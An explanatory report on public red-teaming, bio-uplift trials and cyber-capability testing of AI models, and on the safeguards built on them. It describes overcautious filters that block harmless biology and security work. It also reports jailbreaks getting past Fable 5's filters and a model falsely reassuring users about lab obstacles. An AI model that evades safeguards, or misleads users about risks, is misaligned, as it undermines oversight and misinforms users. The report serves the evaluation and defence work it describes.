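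### What the Singapore figures measure

The participants submitted 2,209 responses that they considered biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them, or 60%. Of the accepted responses, 86.1% took a single prompt. The scoring encouraged this, because a success with one prompt earned three points, a success with three prompts earned one, and a longer conversation earned nothing. IMDA wanted short examples it could turn into automated tests. Even so, people didn't need long or elaborate conversations to get biased answers.

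Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted responses, partly because participants submitted more in those languages (1,380, against 829 in English). The acceptance rate, which is a fairer comparison, was also higher for regional languages, at 67.2% against 49.2% for English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the participants' fluency influenced the result. People who write more easily in Thai than in English will probably find it easier to set up a revealing situation in Thai.

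The choice of judges may have widened the gap. IMDA's own staff scored the English responses, while an annotator from each country scored those in its regional language. If people inside a culture recognise more violations than outsiders do, as the matched raters in STAR did for hate speech, the regional rate could be higher even if the model behaved identically in both languages. The annotators' role was also awkward because each was the sixth member of a national delegation whose other five members were competing for prizes, as two Japanese participants explain in the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024).

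The teams' impressions conflicted with the scores on Indonesian, Malay and Mandarin. The teams from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and India told the others that harmful responses were easier to get in English, while the other five teams had more success in their own languages. IMDA concluded that, compared with English, the models did significantly worse in every regional language except Mandarin and Hindi.

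None of these percentages is an attack success rate, because participants submitted only the responses they already thought were biased, and nobody counted the harmless ones. Participants flagged 5,313 answers, 2,209 in person and 3,104 in a later online round with 308 participants. Chia (2025), in the Straits Times article *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*, mistakenly described 5,313 as the number of answers the models generated and wrote that more than half of them turned out to be biased. The share of biased answers in everyday use could be much lower.

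The experts often disagreed about what was biased. Annotators rejected 857 of the in-person submissions and left 17 in dispute. IMDA questions some of the complaints. One participant flagged a model for suggesting cities in Bihar to a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner, although many Indians prefer a partner from their own region. When a question forces a model to choose between two groups, it may just pick whichever comes first. By contrast, the Chinese team complained that models sometimes favoured a disadvantaged group without factual basis to sound fair.

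A second round in January 2026 avoided much of this difficulty. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make simulated applications leak protected data. Success meant obtaining a hidden piece of text, so nobody had to decide whether an answer was offensive. Three of the four classes of attempt succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, and one succeeded less often. This is better evidence than the 2024 figures provide that safeguards are often weaker outside English, though not against every kind of attempt.

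### Open recruitment in the United States

The American standards agency NIST recruited much more widely for a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join its online red-teaming round. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Several people who wrote the paper work for Humane Intelligence, which helped run both the pilot and the Singapore challenge, so they have an interest in the method's success.

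Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make mistakes, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

Almost any tester can recognise most of these failures, such as a spoiler. Food is a partial exception, because a person with a severe allergy might notice a dangerous meal plan that looks fine to everyone else. An open call can attract such people without seeking them out, and the 457 participants probably included several. But an open call is less likely to attract members of a small minority by chance. If a few do take part and the organisers average everyone's ratings, the majority's ratings can still outweigh theirs.

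ARIA combined more kinds of evidence than the other exercises. It included model tests, red-teaming and field tests with people, and it collected both participants' own impressions and expert ratings. NIST (2025) concludes that evaluators can combine all this in one transparent assessment. The pilot therefore mainly demonstrates a procedure, and it provides little evidence on whether a broad public finds problems that a developer's own team would miss.

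The highest scorers could join an in-person exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Virginia. Four developers submitted models or applications for the exercise. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that participants found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. The full findings were never published, reportedly for political reasons.

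One of the report's writers confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report remained unpublished. The writer gives the date as January 2025, when a new American administration took office, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. Without the report, customers can't tell whether the four developers fixed the flaws, and other developers can't check their own products for them.

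### Whether developers changed their models

OpenAI reported that it strengthened a defence in DALL-E because of outside testers. The Google and Singapore studies have no comparable public result. Weidinger and colleagues explain how their method could improve testing, but don't describe any change that Google made to the model.

After the Singapore challenge, a spokesman for AI Singapore, a national programme whose purpose is to serve the region, said that its developers were studying the findings to improve SEA-LION, according to Chia. But no developer appears to have publicly said that it changed a model because of the challenge.

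There are practical reasons for this. The developers had volunteered their models in response to an open call, but OpenAI and Google had not. Because the models were already public, no release depended on the findings. Singapore's testers had more freedom than OpenAI's to decide what counts as harm, but less power to get problems fixed.

IMDA planned to extend the challenge's influence by turning the accepted responses into a benchmark that developers could run on each new model. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark by local researchers for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found about a year after the challenge that models still struggled with culturally nuanced risks. It was a separate test, so it can't show whether the four models in the challenge or their successors had improved.

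### The cost to testers

Participants may wonder whom the exercise was for when developers gain useful data and nothing visibly changes. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, asks whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". The question is most pressing for testers who have to provoke a model into insulting their own group.

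South Korean researchers measured how red-teaming affects testers from a stereotyped group in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory word, and often assume that their graduates are less capable. This prejudice can look like a fair judgement of merit, even though family income and place of residence also affect who gets into an elite university.

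Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Many drew on their own lives. A private tutor, for example, used what older colleagues had said about parents who hire only graduates of prestigious universities.

Participants also noticed harm in answers without open insults. In 27 cases, a chatbot described discrimination as an unchangeable fact of life, sometimes advising the person to overcome it through individual effort. Participants considered this harmful because it made the victim responsible for solving a social problem, though an outsider might think the advice was realistic.

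The Korean study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that these people found more than others would have. Participants believed their experience let them ask deeper questions, and their examples make this plausible. But they judged their own success, whereas STAR used separate raters and found no significant advantage for matched attackers. The Korean study is better evidence of what participants noticed than of how well they attacked.

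The researchers gave them psychological questionnaires before and after the task, and expressed the changes as an effect size:

d = (average change) / (standard deviation of the changes)

Distress rose (d = 1.08), as did negative emotions (d of about 1.0). A d of 1 means the average change was as large as the typical variation between participants. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their group (d = 0.71) and thought less well of the group or their place in it (d = 0.47, only just statistically significant). Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions didn't change significantly.

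Five of the 20 participants reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heartbeat, and others felt hurt, ashamed or drained. Part of the pain came from the authority people gave the chatbot. One participant, who knew it had learned from huge amounts of text, said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Some began to wonder whether the prejudice was true.

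These effects appeared despite unusually careful precautions. The researchers had excluded applicants with signs of trauma, and staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Testers could stop early and still receive full pay. Afterwards, they had a breathing exercise, a conversation about the experience and an offer of free counselling. The researchers also suggest rewarding testers for finding good answers, so that they can succeed without getting the model to produce an insult.

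The study had no long-term follow-up and no control group, so it isn't clear how long the harm lasted or exactly what caused it. Reading offensive text about any group, or doing 45 minutes of difficult work, might have had a similar effect. A company's professional testers could face the same material for months, but a study of a single session can't show whether they would get used to it or suffer more harm.

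A developer could reduce the burden by having outsiders attack the model and asking members of the targeted group to judge a limited number of the results. STAR offers some support for this, since outsiders broke the targeted rule about as often as group members did. Group members would still have to read the insults, but they wouldn't have to coax them out of the model. One Korean participant felt ashamed of having tried to make ChatGPT call him inferior, even though every attempt failed.

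Yet some people would lose a role they valued. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. Several said they had rarely been able to speak openly about this kind of discrimination, and were proud to use what they knew about it to protect others.

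## Biology tests that compare novices and experts

The Korean graduates could recognize a chatbot's harmful answer by reading it, but a virologist can't tell from a correct answer about a pathogen whether it would help anyone build a weapon. That depends on who asked, what they could already find online, and whether they could carry out the instructions in a laboratory. To find out, researchers have to watch people try with and without the model.

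### Why a written test is not enough

AI models do very well on written biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading model of 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory problems. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic tested in September 2026, scored 0.58 on a version of this test, compared with an expert average of 0.221.

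A high score shows that the model can answer an expert's question. Experts write these questions in technical terms that a beginner might not think to use, and they would notice if an answer was wrong. The questions are also short, but making a pathogen takes weeks of manual work, and one early mistake can ruin all the later steps.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out a related gap in standard red-teaming. Reports rarely include a baseline showing what a motivated person could do with a search engine. If a model reveals something already on the first page of search results, the red team has found a policy violation but little added danger.

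Anthropic plans to retire an automated test that asks models to design DNA, because it doubts that a passing design would work in a living cell. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models also score below older ones only because they refuse more questions.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers start with people of a known skill level, such as students with little laboratory experience, and randomly assign each person to one of two groups. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use the model. Random assignment should make the groups about equally talented and motivated, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

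Testers can't ask participants to make a weapon, so they assign a proxy task. It may be a harmless version of the dangerous work or only a part of it, such as a written plan. Experts then grade the results without knowing which participants had access to the model.

The proxy is usually the weakest part of the design, because people who do well on it might still fail at the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to first check how well proxy results predict results on similar tasks.

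Researchers can express the result as relative uplift, which is the ratio U, or as absolute uplift, which is a difference:

Absolute uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate without it)

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which one task required novices to keep human cells alive and growing. With AI models, 53 of 77 novices succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 who had the internet alone (55.3%). The absolute uplift was about 14 percentage points, and the relative uplift (the ratio of the two success rates) was 1.25.

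Some of this gap could be due to chance. The usual formula for a difference between two proportions gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 29 points, so the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. Narrowing that range would require more participants.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift studies should worry more about missing a real effect than about raising a false alarm, the reverse of most research, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than restricting a safe one. They recommend recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. A result that isn't statistically significant shouldn't count as evidence of safety unless a further test shows that any uplift is too small to worry about.

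### The first trials, in early 2024

Early trials covered only planning. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American think tank RAND, compared attack plans that teams had written with and without a chatbot. The study involved 15 teams of three, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Judges scored each plan on a nine-point scale for whether it would work. Plans written with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64), according to a summary by the certification company AI CERTs. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about two out of three such experiments. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. With so few teams, though, one unusually able team could shift the average. The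 highest-scoring team concentrated on getting around a chatbot's restrictions, and its score could reflect the team's talent or the chatbot's help.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of GPT-4, with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. The participants answered five written tasks, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

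The experts' larger gain (0.88, compared with 0.25 for the students) could come from the model they used instead of their training, because they had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. Walsh argued that neither the RAND nor the OpenAI findings should count as conclusive.

Neither trial included laboratory work. The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out this limitation when it announced a joint project with OpenAI to study whether newer models could help non-experts overcome the practical barriers to such work.

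### The trial behind Anthropic's 2025 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter safeguards than it used for earlier models. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason was that Anthropic's internal trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, including one with novices, showed "notable uplift" in acquiring biological weapons.

The evidence behind such decisions was often weak. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues criticise developers' trials, including Anthropic's, for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Anthropic could still justify caution without a precise estimate, because releasing the model without stronger safeguards could have contributed to a catastrophe if the uplift was real, whereas the risk of adding them was that some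 users would meet unnecessary refusals.

OpenAI was preparing for the same problem. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors to its o3 model to reach its high-risk tier for biology. OpenAI was most concerned about people with little or no scientific training.

### Two studies of the mid-2025 models

Two larger studies published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. They tested roughly the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results is unlikely to come from the models.

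| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Tasks | Written questions and computer work | Laboratory work with harmless materials |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Result with models | About 17% accuracy | 5.2% finished the core tasks |
| Result with internet only | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% finished the core tasks |
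| Relative uplift (95% interval) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models appeared to help novices a great deal. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. But only ten participants, all without a science background, answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific training and did the computer tasks, usually one each. A few participants also found some of the test questions online.

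In the laboratory, nine people finished the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of them had models and five didn't. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, so they recruited too few people to measure a difference between rates this low. Even if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

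The participants' partial progress is more informative. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. Cell culture went about six days faster with models. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

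The two studies look less contradictory in absolute terms. Accuracy on the written tests rose by about 12 percentage points, and success in cell culture, where models helped most clearly, rose by about 14. The relative uplift is much larger on the written tests because novices without a model got almost everything wrong. This doesn't explain why models made less difference in the other laboratory tasks.

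### Why good advice can fail in a laboratory

A novice can hand in a model's answer without understanding it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so participants sometimes made the answers worse. A model can write most of a plan, but in a laboratory someone still has to keep samples free of contamination and recognise when cells look unhealthy.

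These skills are hard to learn from text. In the laboratory trial, people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less useful, while those without access increasingly believed that AI would have helped them.

Wrong advice also matters more in a laboratory, where an error that might lose a point in a graded plan can waste days. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes about the DNA sequences and supplies needed for the next task. Participants with access to models sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to have chosen the right ones.

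Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. The participants who used models most were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so it is uncertain whether more practice would help.

Written tests can therefore overstate the danger from novices. The laboratory trial could also understate it, because participants worked alone for eight weeks with models that are now more than a year old, and most had not yet learned to use them well. But they also had a fully equipped laboratory and were given materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

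### Trials of the 2026 models

Anthropic later returned to written tasks in two uplift trials of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. One trial covered virology protocols and the other covered catastrophic scenarios. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report, gives some of the results. In the virology trial, participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophic scenarios trial, graders did not judge any plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

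These error counts compare one model with another, so they don't measure uplift over ordinary tools. They may also be noisy. People who used Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 critical errors, a whole error fewer than people who used its successor. The drop to 4.3 therefore suggests greater ability but doesn't measure it precisely.

Anthropic put more weight on specialists' judgement for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Experts in biology and chemical defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist but a third gave it 0, so with this few raters, the result can depend on which experts are chosen.

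Anthropic also asked its science fellows to try designing a dangerous agent. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but reviewers considered the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the laboratory steps and practical arrangements. The fellows also needed their own scientific knowledge to ask useful questions.

In a defensive exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in AI models to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the other teams outscored one of them on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without it, so the exercise didn't measure how much it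 helped.

### What novices, specialists and officials can judge

Testing novices shows whether people can use a model's advice. An expert may unconsciously fill in a step missing from the instructions, but a beginner gets stuck there. Novices can also succeed where experts expect them to fail. More than half of the laboratory trial's participants managed cell culture with only the internet, though specialists had expected it to be difficult to learn without a teacher.

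Specialists notice a model's errors that novices follow. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and numbers that turned out to be guesses. The model rarely invented a citation but sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found. It also tended to reassure users about practical obstacles until challenged. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to question the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward. The model is therefore less useful to beginners than its fluent answers make it seem.

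Biosecurity officials can judge whether the obstacle a model removes matters. Laboratory advice is of little use to a novice who can't obtain a pathogen, whereas a state programme may lack only a rare kind of specialist. Anthropic considers this difference in its decisions, and cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

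Officials and specialists can also misjudge how hard the work is. Before the laboratory trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The actual rates were about half the first figure and a fifth of the second. Hong and colleagues consulted experts in biosecurity, virology and national security on the trial's design and on whether it was safe to publish. The trial gave such experts a record of where beginners fail, which they had lacked.

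### How Anthropic turned the results into safeguards

Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need for a new weapon. Trials with novices are mainly relevant to the first threshold, and specialists' ratings to the second.

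Anthropic can't say with confidence that its recent models cross the first threshold, but treats them as if they do. Filters check conversations as they happen, and exemptions require approval. The company also pays people who find ways around the filters and guards against theft of the models.

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 didn't cross the second threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold, largely because it produced few new ideas and had poor strategic judgement. Anthropic still gave both models stronger biology safeguards than these conclusions required.

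Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable, which is for everyone and has strict filters, and Claude Mythos, which is for approved organisations. When Fable 5's filters detected a restricted question, they passed it to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic knew this would block many harmless questions, but developing more precise filters first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

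On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the filters. Staff had rewritten the rules that define forbidden content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filters on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Patients could more easily get help with laboratory results, and students with coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

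Anthropic kept the two forms for its November 2026 models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic restricts the models' hacking abilities in a similar way.

The trials support some restriction, but they don't show how far it should go. No public trial has compared novices using Fable 5.2 with novices using the internet alone, or measured how much of the uplift its filters remove. Earlier safeguards seem to have been weak. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the mid-2025 models.

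### What the safeguards cost researchers

Much legitimate biology looks like weapons research. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make some vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. A filter that blocks every question about pathogens and toxins would also block questions about this work. Anthropic admitted in August that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

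Three months later, in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, Turner (2026) found the new model impressive but warned that "any real bio work" would probably hit a guardrail. This is one user's impression, and Turner doesn't report how often it happened.

The safeguards mostly affect researchers in particular fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The safeguards account for the gap, so they barely affected the average. But a virologist who asks only about viruses could lose access to the stronger model for most of a day's work, while an astronomer might never notice the filters.

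Approved access reduces this burden for some researchers. The life-sciences programme was still invitation-only in September, according to the software company IntuitionLabs, but by November researchers could apply. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which could be a serious obstacle for a drug company with unpublished compounds or a hospital with patient records. Anthropic is developing a system to run the monitoring on the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep their existing exemptions from data storage, but Anthropic mentions no such arrangement for biologists.

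OpenAI has a similar programme with a similar problem. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. OpenAI says applicants for its biology access must prove their identity and affiliation, and show that the research fits their institution's mission. A university laboratory can probably meet these conditions, but an independent scientist may not be able to, however harmless the project.

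These checks are better at excluding a lone novice than a state weapons programme, which could apply through a respectable institute and describe its work as vaccine research. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary science. Monitoring after approval is meant to catch such attackers. This is one reason the company wants to keep the data that some researchers would prefer not to share.

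## Cyber tests and the decision to restrict a release

Hacking is quicker to test than biology, where even a good answer from a model has to hold up through weeks of laboratory work before it can hurt anyone. Testers can run an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and see whether it works. In 2026, results from hacking tests led Anthropic and OpenAI to limit who could use their strongest models, and the US government intervened in two of those releases.

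### One flaw, three viewpoints

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit for it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the exploit would have let someone forge the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. A fake banking site could then have looked genuine.

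An attacker would want the exploit because one such flaw may be enough for a series of frauds. The maintainers of wolfSSL need the same finding to repair the flaw, and a working exploit proves that the report deserves their time. Government officials have to consider every affected device, including those in their own agencies. Foreign intelligence services may be looking for the same flaw, so officials will want to know who learned of it first and how soon the repair will reach everyone.

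A request to find a program's flaws looks much the same whether it comes from a thief or the program's owner, so a model can't reliably tell which one is asking. This is the dual-use problem. Anthropic first dealt with it by giving Mythos Preview only to defenders. The wolfSSL flaw now has a patch.

### What defenders did with early access

About 50 organisations received the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had never done this before for a model it wasn't selling.

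Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. A bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

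Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Far fewer repairs followed.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
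| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws with a patch | 75 |

Only 14% of the 530 flaws, which include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked, had a patch. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted flaws of every severity and found 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%. These figures are early, because most maintainers were still within the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow before publishing a flaw. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

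Companies that used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but generally available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code and had the staff to do it. At this stage, having people to fix flaws mattered more than having the strongest model to find them.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since attackers could exploit unpatched flaws, but outsiders can't check most of its numbers until the patches arrive. Mozilla's fixes are stronger evidence, because Mozilla had to accept each flaw as real before repairing it.

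On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They came from more than 15 countries, which became important ten days later.

### The same model with and without safeguards

In its 22 May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. It released one on 9 June, after doubling the number of staff working on safeguards during the month before. Everyone could use the filtered version, Claude Fable 5, but only Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking filters.

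Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports capability tests run with all safeguards off. Claude Opus 4.8 was already on general sale, so it represents what the public could use before the launch.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Progress towards a full exploit in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 69% | 40% |
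| Full exploit in a test version of Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 could reproduce flaws almost as well as the restricted models, but it rarely turned them into working exploits, whereas Mythos 5 usually did. Schneier's objection therefore has some support on finding flaws, but most of the new danger came from exploiting them. The Firefox test left out the browser's other defences, so Mythos 5 would succeed much less often against a real, up-to-date browser.

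The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether early versions of Mythos 5 could carry an attack through an entire simulated network. The model completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It reached step 21 of 23 in a similar simulation with basic defences, which no model has finished. It failed to take over a simulated industrial plant, which Mythos Preview had managed in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, poorly protected networks once it was inside. The simulations had no human defenders, so they don't show how the model would do against a well-run company.

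Anthropic then had to test whether Fable's filters would keep these abilities from the public. One detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block it. When the filters block an exchange, Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place on most interfaces. When testers ran the Chrome exercise on Fable without trying to evade the filters, the filters caught 407 of 410 attempts.

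Other testers did try to evade them, with very different results:

| Who attacked | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| An unnamed outside partner using 30 publicly known jailbreaks | Fable 5 | No harmful answers to single requests |
| A public contest with about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Two successes, both on simpler tasks |
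| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| AISI | Fable 5 | Answers to single hacking questions within hours, and parts of longer attacks after about two more days |

A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak gets the model to do most or all of the forbidden tasks in an area. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable by launch, though AISI had made progress towards one and was still testing.

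AISI's result gives a better idea than the contest of what a skilled attacker could do. The contest's attack success rate was 0.002%, but its participants couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, and they attacked a different model. AISI's specialists found a weakness in an afternoon's work that 30 known jailbreaks hadn't exposed. AISI cautioned against using that time to compare Fable with other models, since it was still adapting its methods.

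### Refusing a defender is also a failure

Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter may reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model and expected users to find it frustrating.

Anthropic said at launch that the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Security engineers, like virologists, may be affected much more than the average user.

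Because most people who ask security questions are not criminals, even an accurate filter can stop many more defenders than attackers. Suppose one in 1,000 security requests comes from an attacker, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the others. For every request from an attacker, it will block about ten from defenders. Those defenders may then leave flaws unrepaired, while the attacker tries a different tool. A developer that reports only the attacks it blocked leaves out this harm to defenders.

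Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to reduce how much safeguards hinder security professionals by letting them apply for access with fewer restrictions. As in biology, people without institutional backing may miss out. A volunteer who maintains a small software library may not bother to apply, even if thousands of companies depend on it.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, describes the order's call for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws, but it disclaimed any power to license models. Just Security,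 a law and policy journal, argued that a compulsory license would have to be based on an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block one that wasn't.

The Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict access to the models. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

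Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and called the jailbreak too narrow to justify recalling a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later gave weaker models the same task. Several found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

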